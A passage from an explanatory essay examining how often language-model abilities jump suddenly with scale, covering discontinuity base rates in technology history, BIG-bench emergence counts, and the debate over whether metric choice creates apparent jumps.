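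An example from ecology suggests that a systematic count can differ greatly from what striking single studies would lead a reader to expect. Many studies of single ecosystems report thresholds beyond which the ecosystem responds much more strongly to pressures such as pollution or warming. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* contrasts these reports with a synthesis that did not find the same pattern. Of the 36 meta-analyses in the synthesis, which covered about 4,600 measured effects, only three fitted a threshold beyond which new kinds of response appear. This doesn't prove that thresholds are rare, because simulations showed that moderate noise can hide real ones.

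### Counting jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts took a more systematic approach to a related question. Its staff looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology, hoping to learn how likely such progress is in AI. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the formula behind the measure that the group also applied to AlexNet:

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly gain − years since the last value

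For example, suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention now takes it to 800, the measure has made 200 / 2 = 100 years of progress in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of trend. The researchers called an advance a discontinuity if it was more than 10 years ahead and a large one if it was more than 100 years ahead. They called it robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

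AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty (53 percent) had at least one discontinuity, and twelve (32 percent) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and an Egyptian pyramid.

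These shares are high partly because the researchers were looking for discontinuities. They collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then favored measures that had good data and looked most likely to contain a discontinuity. They acknowledged that this skews the results and treated the shares as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even among trends that people suggested for their abruptness, about two thirds had no large, robust discontinuity.

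The length of the record also matters, because some of the trends span centuries or millennia, which leaves plenty of time for a rare event. On average, a trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per year, or roughly a 2 percent chance of one in twenty years. Though rare, these discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of all progress. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the results made her think discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common.

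Grace also looked at whether jumps were becoming more frequent. Most of the jumps in the data happened after 1800, but she cautioned that better records might explain this. She saw no obvious increase from 1800 on. Of the nine robust jumps since 1900, seven had happened by 1960, halfway through the period. This is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that faster technological progress doesn't automatically bring more frequent jumps.

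Fixing a number did not remove all the judgement. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship size follows a straight line or an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it follows a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier data on warships better. The choice of measure can matter even more. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable was about 2,000 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

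The investigation included only two trends in AI, and neither had a discontinuity equal to ten years of earlier progress. Ratings of the best chess program rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet fell short of the threshold, as described in the previous section. Ten years is a demanding threshold in a field where many benchmarks don't last that long. The criterion also measures progress over time, while most of the dispute about language models concerns progress with scale. A gain that is sudden as scale increases can be gradual over the years, and a gain that is gradual with scale can arrive suddenly if a company builds a much larger model.

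In the blog post *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection in AI Impacts' sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a base rate of 24 percent for the 50 technologies, and guessed that about four technologies would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large, robust discontinuity.

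Sempere's denominator is better than AI Impacts', but his definition of a discontinuity is looser, because he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgement. A reader involved in the AI Impacts project pointed out that the two lists shared eight technologies, and that Sempere considered seven of them plausible cases of a big discontinuity. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in only three. Eight is a small sample, and the two projects may have examined different aspects of each technology, but the comparison suggests that progress that seems abrupt often turns out not to be when it is measured.

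### Tests that would separate a trend from a selection

A random sample of 20 tasks can distinguish rare jumps from common ones far better than four jumps chosen from a pool of 200. Suppose researchers draw the 20 tasks before seeing any results, then count the jumps. If jumps occur in 2 percent of tasks, the probability of finding three or more is 0.7 percent. If they occur in 30 percent, it is 96 percent. To test whether jumps are becoming more frequent, researchers would also need to know how many tasks were examined in each period, so that they could compare jumps per hundred tasks instead of jumps per year.

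Researchers would also have to define a jump in advance, including the metric, the shape of the earlier trend and the size of gain that counts. Otherwise they could try several definitions and report only the one that showed a jump. If noise alone gives each metric an independent 5 percent chance of showing a jump, a researcher who tries five metrics has a 23 percent chance of finding at least one. Trying several definitions can also hide a jump. One reader of Sempere's post complained that almost any development looks continuous to someone who digs through enough archives and tries enough variables.

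Evidence from medicine suggests that this precaution matters. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when investigators had to declare that outcome in advance, only two did. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which their investigators might have reported as the main result if the rule had not existed. Other things may have changed around 2000, but the comparison shows how much choosing the measure afterwards could affect the results.

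The number of models tested matters as much as the number of tasks. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 10 to 70 percent while a model's parameters increase tenfold. Researchers who test only the smallest and largest models will see one jump of 60 points. If they add four models in between, each about 1.6 times as large as the last, they will see five steps of 12 points. They also need several models smaller than those where the rise begins, to establish the earlier trend. AI Impacts likewise did not measure a discontinuity at any data point with fewer than two earlier points.

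Researchers should also train each size of model several times with different seeds, the random starting points of training. Suppose 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of training runs learn a skill at five increasing model sizes. The chance of success rises gradually, but each run either learns the skill or doesn't. With only one run per size, there is a better than even chance that all the models up to some size fail and all the larger ones succeed, which looks like a threshold. With twenty runs per size, the gradual rise would usually be visible.

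Finally, people on both sides could record forecasts before the next models exist. Steinhardt's offer to bet was a step in this direction, but it was open-ended, and at least one jump is almost certain among 500 developments even if jumps are rare. A bet on ten tasks named in advance would be much more informative, because the chance of at least one jump would be 18 percent if jumps are rare and 97 percent if they are common. Forecasters could also predict each task's score from smaller models, which would test whether a jump was unforeseeable as well as whether it occurred.

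## Counts over whole sets of benchmark tasks

Researchers can estimate how common jumps are by testing several sizes of model on a large benchmark and classifying every task, including those where performance changed little. Most of the counts still quoted date from 2022 and cover obsolete models such as GPT-3. These counts are now mainly of historical interest, but their dependence on the counting rules is still relevant.

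### BIG-bench and its two scores

The best-known of these benchmarks is BIG-bench, which Srivastava and colleagues presented in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022). Its 204 tasks range from linguistics and mathematics to common sense. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of BIG-bench's 450 authors, reports that performance improved gradually with model size on tasks that mainly needed knowledge or memory, but jumped at particular sizes on tasks with several steps or brittle metrics.

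The BIG-bench team used two scores to tell these patterns apart. Both start from the overall gain *G*, which is a task's highest score minus its lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to the smaller model. They then divide *G* by a typical step *d* from one model to the next larger one:

linearity = *G* / √(mean of *d*²)

breakthroughness = *G* / √(median of *d*²)

One very large step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so a curve with such a step has low linearity and high breakthroughness.

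GPT-3's scores on two-digit addition, given earlier, rose from 2 to 100 percent across eight model sizes, in steps of 2.1, −0.6, 1.0, 4.4, 3.0, 43.6 and 44.5 points. Ignoring signs, the median step is 3.0 points, so breakthroughness is 98 / 3.0 = 33. The two large steps raise the root-mean-square step to 23.7 points, so linearity is 98 / 23.7 = 4.1. Seven equal steps would have given 7 on both measures.

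The French-to-English translation scores that Steinhardt relied on have almost the same linearity, 4.2, and a breakthroughness of 13, which is still well above 7 even though the one large step comes first, before there is any trend to break. Neither formula depends on the order of the steps.

Neither score depends on the size of the gain either, because both are ratios. If every model's addition score were a hundred times smaller, so that the best model got only 1 percent of the sums right, breakthroughness would still be 33. With only three models there are two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean, so the two scores are always equal and can't distinguish a jump from a steady rise.

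Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, applied the scores to OPT, a family of language models from Meta. They tested six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 74 of BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks. The scores alone did not identify the patterns well enough, so the researchers also inspected the curves by eye. They selected 12 tasks as linear and 6 as breakthroughs. The breakthroughs make up 8 percent of the 74 tasks, but the researchers were looking for clear examples and did not try to classify every task.

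Random variation between training runs can also change how a task is classified. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a counting task with hundreds of random seeds, keeping the data and settings the same. As the models grew, performance jumped sharply with one seed and followed a nearly straight line with another. BIG-bench's curves, like most others, were based on one training run per model size.

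### Two counts from 2022

Google's PaLM, a language model from April 2022, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In *PaLM*, Chowdhery and colleagues (2022) compared the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters with the gain from 62 to 540 billion. On roughly a quarter of about 150 BIG-bench tasks, the second gain was so much larger that they called the improvement discontinuous.

This is close to the definition of a jump used here, because it compares a gain with an earlier trend, and the two increases in model size were similar, at about eightfold and ninefold. But the trend is based on a single step. A smooth S-shaped curve through 5, 20 and 55 percent would also look discontinuous, since the gain rises from 15 points to 35. A score that was too low by chance at 62 billion parameters would have the same effect, because it would make the first gain smaller and the second larger.

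Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, using results from GPT-3, PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model with up to 137 billion parameters. They applied their definition of emergence, described earlier. Which scores count as near random guessing is a matter of judgement, as they admitted, so two of them worked together and kept only the labels they both felt sure of. Counting up their lists gives these totals:

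| Pattern | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| Flat, with no model better than guessing | 45 | 21% |
| Other | 40 | 19% |

The "other" group includes 27 tasks where models beat guessing but size made no consistent difference, and five where larger models did worse. Among only the tasks with a clear improvement, 67 out of 125, or 54 percent, were emergent. The emergent share of all tasks is also correct, but it measures how common emergence was across the whole collection rather than among improvements.

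The label "emergent" is weak evidence that performance on a task rose suddenly. Of the 67 tasks labelled emergent, 48 got the label with the largest GPT-3, LaMDA or PaLM model, so only one score in that model family was clearly above guessing. The next smaller GPT-3 model had one thirteenth as many parameters as the largest. Three other tasks got the label with PaLM's smallest version, so the only smaller models to compare it with were ones that other teams had trained on different text.

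Size doesn't fully explain the remaining cases either. The mid-sized version of PaLM did better than random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed, although it had fewer than half as many parameters as either and took less computation to train. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design differences may explain this.

They also checked which kinds of task were most likely to be emergent and found no clear trend. The share of emergent tasks was relatively low in arithmetic and mathematics, not especially high in logical reasoning, and near the top in analogies and social reasoning. This fits poorly with the BIG-bench summary, which associated breakthroughs with multi-step tasks. Different definitions may explain part of the discrepancy, because breakthroughness does not require small models to score near chance.

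### The list of 137

Jason Wei, the first author of that paper, later published *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a blog post that people sometimes cite as evidence that emergence is common. It combines four kinds of entry:

| Entries | Number | Out of how many? |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench tasks | 67 | 210 |
| MMLU topics | 51 | 57 |
| Single tasks from other papers | 7 | Unknown |
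| Prompting and training methods | 12 | Unknown |

The last 19 entries have the same weakness as Steinhardt's list, so the total of 137 can't be turned into a base rate.

For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, the share of subjects on the list can be calculated, and it is high, at 51 subjects or 89 percent. But 44 of the 51 joined the list at the same point, when DeepMind's Chinchilla model went from 7 to 70 billion parameters. By Wei and colleagues' figures, the larger version took about 66 times as much computation to train. There was no version in between, so a subject would qualify however gradually its scores rose.

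The topics are also far from independent. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model needs both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format, and they attribute the emergent pattern on MMLU to the format. A model that learns to pick a letter from four options can improve in law, anatomy and marketing at once, so the jumps on 51 topics may be closer to one jump measured 51 times.

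### Counting the predictable tasks instead

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) counts the tasks that improve predictably. It uses results from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), who trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 46 tasks for *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*.

Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's score against pretraining loss instead of the number of parameters. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, were predictable. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average over many tasks, where irregularities can cancel out, so this result contradicts their paper's title less than it seems to.

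The other 61 percent is an upper limit on the share of tasks with jumps. Lourie and colleagues sorted these 28 tasks into five patterns: scores that got worse, scores that changed direction, noisy scores, scores with no trend, and breakthroughs, which followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate. Only the last pattern resembles a jump. Some tasks with no trend may have been too hard for models of this size.

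The pattern also depended on details that few people would think to report. Ten tasks appeared both in these results and in another set of training experiments, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends looked different in the two sets. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, seemed to have no trend in the second study because the models in that study covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.

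The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code. So the 39 percent describes 46 tasks under one set of choices, and other choices could easily produce a different number.

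### Counts from 2026

In August 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) still cited the 39 percent figure when discussing how well small models predict large ones. It added that a careful choice of metric reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. The larger counts from 2026 measure how often bigger models do worse.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that answer questions about images. The models came from four families and had 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Within each family, the study compared every smaller model with every larger one on each question category with at least 20 questions. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6 percent), the smaller model got at least five more questions right, which the study counted as worsening.

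The same results give a much higher figure when counted by category instead of by comparison. Each pair of models was compared once in each of 222 categories, and 115 of those categories produced at least one of the 375 cases. The larger model therefore did worse in at least one pair in 52 percent of categories, but in only 3.6 percent of comparisons. A count of tasks that show a jump has the same problem, because a task tested on many models has many chances to show one.

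The count also depends on the threshold, and requiring a lead of ten questions instead of five would leave only 132 cases. A lead of five is 25 percentage points in a category with 20 questions but less than half a point in the largest category, which has over 1,100. Chance alone can also produce a lead of five. If two equally good models disagree on 50 questions, the smaller one will lead by at least five about 24 percent of the time. About a third of Saxena and colleagues' cases passed an ordinary significance test before correction for the number of comparisons, and they advise treating these results as exploratory.

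Two other papers offer weaker evidence. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) counted individual benchmark problems instead of tasks and found that larger models did worse on 7.7 percent of them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) addresses jumps more directly. It measured nine aspects of behaviour in three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, found a clean scaling law for only one aspect, and concluded that jumps dominate. But three sizes give only two steps, and a bigger change in one step than in the other is poor evidence of a jump.

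### Why the shares differ

| Source | What it counted | Models | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhery and colleagues | About 150 BIG-bench tasks | PaLM, three sizes | Last gain far larger than the one before | About 25% |
| Wei and colleagues | 210 BIG-bench tasks | GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM | Near guessing, then well above | 32% |
| Xia and colleagues | 74 BIG-bench tasks | OPT, six sizes | High breakthroughness, checked by eye | 8% (clear examples only) |
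| Wei | 57 MMLU topics | Chinchilla, four sizes | Near guessing, then well above | 89% |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 tasks | 104 small models | Any departure from a predictable line | 61% |
| Saxena and colleagues | 10,434 comparisons | 19 image-and-text models | Smaller model ahead by five questions | 3.6% (worsening, not jumps) |

Much of the spread in the counts comes from differing definitions. Wei and colleagues' rule excludes a task on which accuracy jumps from 40 to 80 percent in one step, because small models already scored well above chance, but it includes a task on which accuracy rises slowly from chance. Chowdhery and colleagues' rule includes the first task and excludes the second, as long as the slow rise is steady.

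The choice of models can matter just as much. All 74 of Xia and colleagues' tasks also appear in Wei and colleagues' lists, where 30 count as emergent, compared with the six that Xia and colleagues selected. But 19 of the 30 became emergent only with PaLM, whose largest version was three times the size of the largest OPT model. Without those 19 tasks, the comparison is 11 to six, and some of the remaining difference must come from Xia and colleagues' preference for clear examples.

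More measurements can make a jump disappear. Xia and colleagues also tested their models at many points during training, which added results between those of the finished models. With these included, accuracy on the six breakthrough tasks rose gradually as the loss fell, though with large fluctuations. Whether a task shows a jump can also depend on the metric, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists this as a possible weakness of breakthroughness.

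Noise makes the labels less reliable, especially on short tests. One of the emergent tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so a model that knows half the answers will typically score up to 9 points too high or too low by luck. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) reports that the largest PaLM model scored 54.2 percent on a test of adjective order and 55.3 percent on a test of following directions, where guessing gives 50 percent on both. Wei and colleagues labelled adjective order emergent and directions flat. They may have used different prompts, but both labels are debatable when the scores are this close to guessing.

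### How tasks get into a benchmark

These shares all describe benchmark tasks, which aren't chosen at random. BIG-bench's contributors looked for problems believed to be beyond the models of the time. A task that current models fail already meets one requirement of Wei and colleagues' definition, that scores start at the bottom of the scale.

Suppose accuracy on every task rises steadily from 0 to 100 percent as models grow a hundredfold, but the rise starts at a different model size for each task. Models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters would then score 0, 50 and 100 percent on a task where the rise starts at 1 billion, and 0, 0 and 50 percent on one where it starts at 10 billion. If the benchmark's makers had only the two smaller models and kept the tasks that both failed, only the second kind would remain. Those tasks would look emergent once the largest model was tested, although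 accuracy on them rises steadily.

Leaving out tasks that models have already mastered also raises the share of tasks that show jumps. Models of every size tested would score near 100 percent on those tasks, so including them would increase the number of tasks without adding any jumps. Some of them may have jumped at smaller sizes, but a count that covers only larger models would not include those jumps. A benchmark of unsolved problems therefore overstates how often a typical ability jumps within the range of sizes tested.

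Very hard tasks have the opposite effect at first, because they stay flat and lower the share of emergent tasks, but they can raise it as models improve. Before PaLM, Wei and colleagues' lists would have had 25 emergent tasks, or 12 percent, and 87 flat ones. PaLM did better than guessing on 42 of the 87, which raised the share to 32 percent. Wei and colleagues considered the 45 tasks still flat in 2022 candidates for future emergence. Under their definition, almost any later success on one of these tasks would raise the share again.

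Some test makers select even more directly. The questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, were chosen to make GPT-3 fail. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size, but the largest version of Gopher scored more than 20 points above guessing, so Wei and colleagues listed truthfulness as an emergent ability. But their BIG-bench lists include the same test among the tasks where size made no consistent difference.

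*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* goes furthest in selecting tasks for their jumps, with a set of 21 BIG-bench tasks labelled an "emergent suite". The suite includes tasks on which PaLM barely improved between 8 and 62 billion parameters and then improved suddenly at 540 billion, along with some that even the largest version could hardly do. It was useful for testing whether a new training method helped on hard tasks, but it can't show how common jumps are, because tasks were chosen for having them.

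## Whether jumps survive a change of metric

Most of the 2022 counts relied on exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that such metrics can make steady progress look like a jump, and that reported jumps disappear when researchers score the same answers differently.

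The preprint of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the published version calls it possibly responsible for some of them. Both versions say that language models may still have emergent abilities. The dispute is therefore about how many of the reported jumps the choice of metric explains, and whether those include the ones that Steinhardt and others relied on.

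### How steady progress can look like a jump

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose a model's loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as its number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N* / *c*)^(−*a*)

Here *c* and *a* are positive constants. The probability of getting a token right is then *p* = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has *L* tokens and mistakes are independent of each other, then

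probability that the whole answer is right = *p*^*L*

expected number of wrong tokens = *L* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies these formulas to answers of ten tokens. Each row can stand for a larger model.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens out of 10 | Whole answer right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
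| 80% | 2 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | under 0.01% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by about one at every step. Exact match hardly changes over the first three rows and then rises by more than 50 points in the last step.

A short test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. On 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent, so a model with a true success rate of 0.6 percent will score zero more often than not. A researcher would need about 500 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues add that testing few large models also makes a rise look sharper.

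Under this formula, exact match can make steady progress on a task look like a jump only if the progress is fast. When the axis for model size is logarithmic, the steepness of the curve depends on *a*, or how fast the loss on the task falls. Longer answers move the curve to the right without making it steeper, because a larger *L* has the same effect as a larger *c*. For exact match to rise from 10 to 90 percent, the loss has to shrink by a factor of 22. If it fell as slowly as the loss on ordinary text in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, this would take over 10¹⁷ times as many parameters.

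### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 that outsiders could query at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the right answer had four or five digits, accuracy by exact match seemed to jump as the models grew. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the curves became much smoother. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*L* predicts.

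*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one edit away from the correct answer, 9724, but it is off by 7,000. This objection is only partly convincing, since a model that gets three of four digits right may well have learned part of the method. The survey also points out that the plot with extra test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis. This axis helps show that small models score above zero, but it makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look modest.

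The missing model sizes are a bigger problem. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query the version with 13 billion parameters, which is where accuracy on two-digit addition shot up in OpenAI's own results. Those results allow a rough check of how much exact match contributed. The sum of two two-digit numbers has at most three digits. If every sum had three and mistakes were independent, the chance of getting each digit right would be the cube root of the accuracy:

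| Two-digit addition (percent) | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sum right | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
| Each digit right (estimate) | 27 | 34 | 33 | 36 | 45 | 49 | 82 | 100 |

The correction makes the curve smoother but doesn't remove the jump. The estimated share of correct digits rises by 22 points as the parameter count grows more than fiftyfold, then by 33 points when it doubles. With only the four sizes that Schaeffer and colleagues had, the estimates would be 34, 36, 49 and 100 percent. These look like a gradually steepening curve because the last step covers a 26-fold increase in size.

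This calculation corrects for only one way a metric can exaggerate progress. A model often outputs whichever token it gives the highest probability. Suppose the probability of the right digit rises from 40 to 46 percent while that of the leading wrong digit falls from 45 to 40 percent. The output then switches from wrong to right, and if this happens on many questions at about the same model size, accuracy jumps although the probabilities have barely changed. Zhao describes the general problem, in which a hidden score changes gradually with scale but the benchmark reports only how often it exceeds a threshold. To find out whether thresholds explain the rest of the jump on addition problems, researchers would need the probabilities.

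### Which metrics produce the claimed jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed BIG-bench to see which metrics the claimed jumps came from. Using the breakthroughness score described earlier, which they call the "emergence score", they found possible jumps on at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, claims of emergence came from only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92 percent of them.

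That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics. If the share were 90 percent, about 90 percent of the jumps would come from them even if the metric made no difference. Zhao and colleagues take the remaining 8 percent to be abilities that are still emergent, but the percentage shows only which metric produced each claim, not whether the jump survived re-scoring.

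The finding about 39 metrics depends on a strict cut-off. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the survey counted a curve only if its emergence score was over 100. A curve for four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would have an emergence score of 8.5. GPT-3's curve for two-digit addition, with an emergence score of 33, would not have counted either.

Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score individual tasks for LaMDA because its outputs were public. When they applied the Brier score to a few multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. It squares the difference between the model's probability for each option and the ideal one (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), then adds up the results, so lower is better.

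Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) objected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a better Brier score need not mean a better grasp of the task. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average score of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75. Neither model can tell which answer is right, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has stopped being overconfident. Du and colleagues read the LaMDA plots as showing that only the largest model beat the score for evenly spread guesses. That would mean the smooth part of the curve mostly covered models that did worse than such guesses, and that the ability itself still appeared at the last increase in model size.

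In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in networks that process images. Some networks compressed small photographs and reconstructed them, with an average error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the count rose sharply at a particular network size. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying a whole set of characters correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump from smooth progress, but they don't show how often this has happened with language models, whose underlying progress may or may not be smooth.

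### Sampling until a model succeeds

Another way to address the resolution problem is to keep the strict metric and measure it much more precisely. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had models answer the same question repeatedly, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, until they succeeded once or twice. If the second success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimated success rate is 2 / 4,000, or 0.05 percent. They gave up after about 100,000 attempts, so they could detect success rates as low as about 0.001 percent.

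They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The tests included writing short programs, working out dates, and naming films from a row of emojis, a task that BIG-bench's creators had used to illustrate breakthroughs. Success rates that an ordinary test would have recorded as zero rose steadily with model size. The researchers used the smaller models to predict that the largest model in one series would solve 5.987 percent of the programming problems, and it solved 5.990 percent. They highlight this result, which was the most accurate of four predictions. The other three were off by 1.7, 2.9 and 19 percent of the true value. All the success rates were 6 percent or lower, so the experiment covers only the start of the curve, before the steep part.

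Some tasks departed from the expected curve even with this precise measurement. If loss follows a scaling law, the negative logarithm of the success rate should shrink by the same factor each time a model doubles in size. Hu and colleagues checked this on eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, progress by this measure got faster as models grew, which they called "accelerated emergence". On the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to give a complete curve. Each task had only 20 questions, which makes the shape of the curves less certain.

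They also proved that requiring several correct steps cannot produce this acceleration if each step follows its own scaling law. The easy steps improve quickly at first, but the hardest step eventually limits the whole answer, so progress by this measure slows down. This undermines one popular use of the *p*^*L* argument, because multiplying probabilities can make a curve look sudden on an ordinary plot but cannot explain a curve whose logarithm still accelerates.

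GPT-3's two-digit addition accelerates in the same way. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, the negative logarithm of its accuracy fell from 3.9 to 2.1, about 10 percent per doubling. It then fell by 72 percent in the next doubling. The assumed number of digits doesn't affect this comparison, because it scales all the values equally. Thresholds could still affect it if OpenAI recorded only each model's most likely answer.

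### Measures that bend anyway

A sudden bend in the loss is better evidence of a jump than one in a strict metric, because loss has no thresholds and does not multiply probabilities. Before Schaeffer and colleagues published their paper, Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores seemed to jump. On all six, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, which supports the view that strict metrics hide progress.

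On three of the six tasks, however, the loss itself started to fall faster at about the size where the score began to rise sharply. These were modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei considers the loss only slightly smoother than the score for modified arithmetic, and points to a large kink in the loss for IPA transliteration that would have been hard to predict.

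LaMDA's training makes these kinks harder to interpret. The model with 29 billion parameters learned from 132 billion tokens, while the next largest, with 69 billion parameters, learned from 292 billion. Scores rose sharply between these two models. Wei and colleagues plotted results against computation, which accounts for the extra text, but a kink is less convincing when model size and the amount of training text both changed.

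Wei and colleagues reported another three tasks or variants of tasks, all with written answers, on which every metric in BIG-bench jumped, including several that give partial credit. This sounds like strong evidence, but one of these metrics was BLEU, the translation score that Steinhardt used, and BLEU also multiplies probabilities. If each word matches the human translation with probability *q*, the shares of matching sequences of one to four words are about *q*, *q*², *q*³ and *q*⁴. Without a penalty for length, the score is then roughly

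BLEU = 100 × *q*^2.5

By this formula, the rise from 5.0 to 25.5 BLEU that Steinhardt singled out corresponds to an increase in matching words from about 30 to 58 percent. The improvement is then about twofold instead of fivefold, but it is still far larger than the next step, from 58 to 61 percent. The choice of metric therefore explains only part of the jump.

Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them throughout training on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, all the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

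The researchers also used continuous metrics for the two sets of exam questions, but this did not remove the threshold. The probability assigned to the right option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but only up to the level a model can reach by giving all options the same probability.

But performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so Du and colleagues found more a delayed start than a jump, as in the invented example of summarising reports in the first section. The four datasets are also less varied than they appear, since one set of word problems is a translation of the other. The 2.2 threshold applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers split it into tokens.

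### Smooth measures of the wrong thing

A smooth curve is evidence against a jump only if it measures the ability in question. Xia and colleagues found that the probability of the right option rose smoothly on almost all the BIG-bench tasks they examined. Du and colleagues replied that the probability of the wrong options rose as well, and that the two separated only towards the end of training. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in LaMDA, where the log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together until a certain model size and then diverged as accuracy rose.

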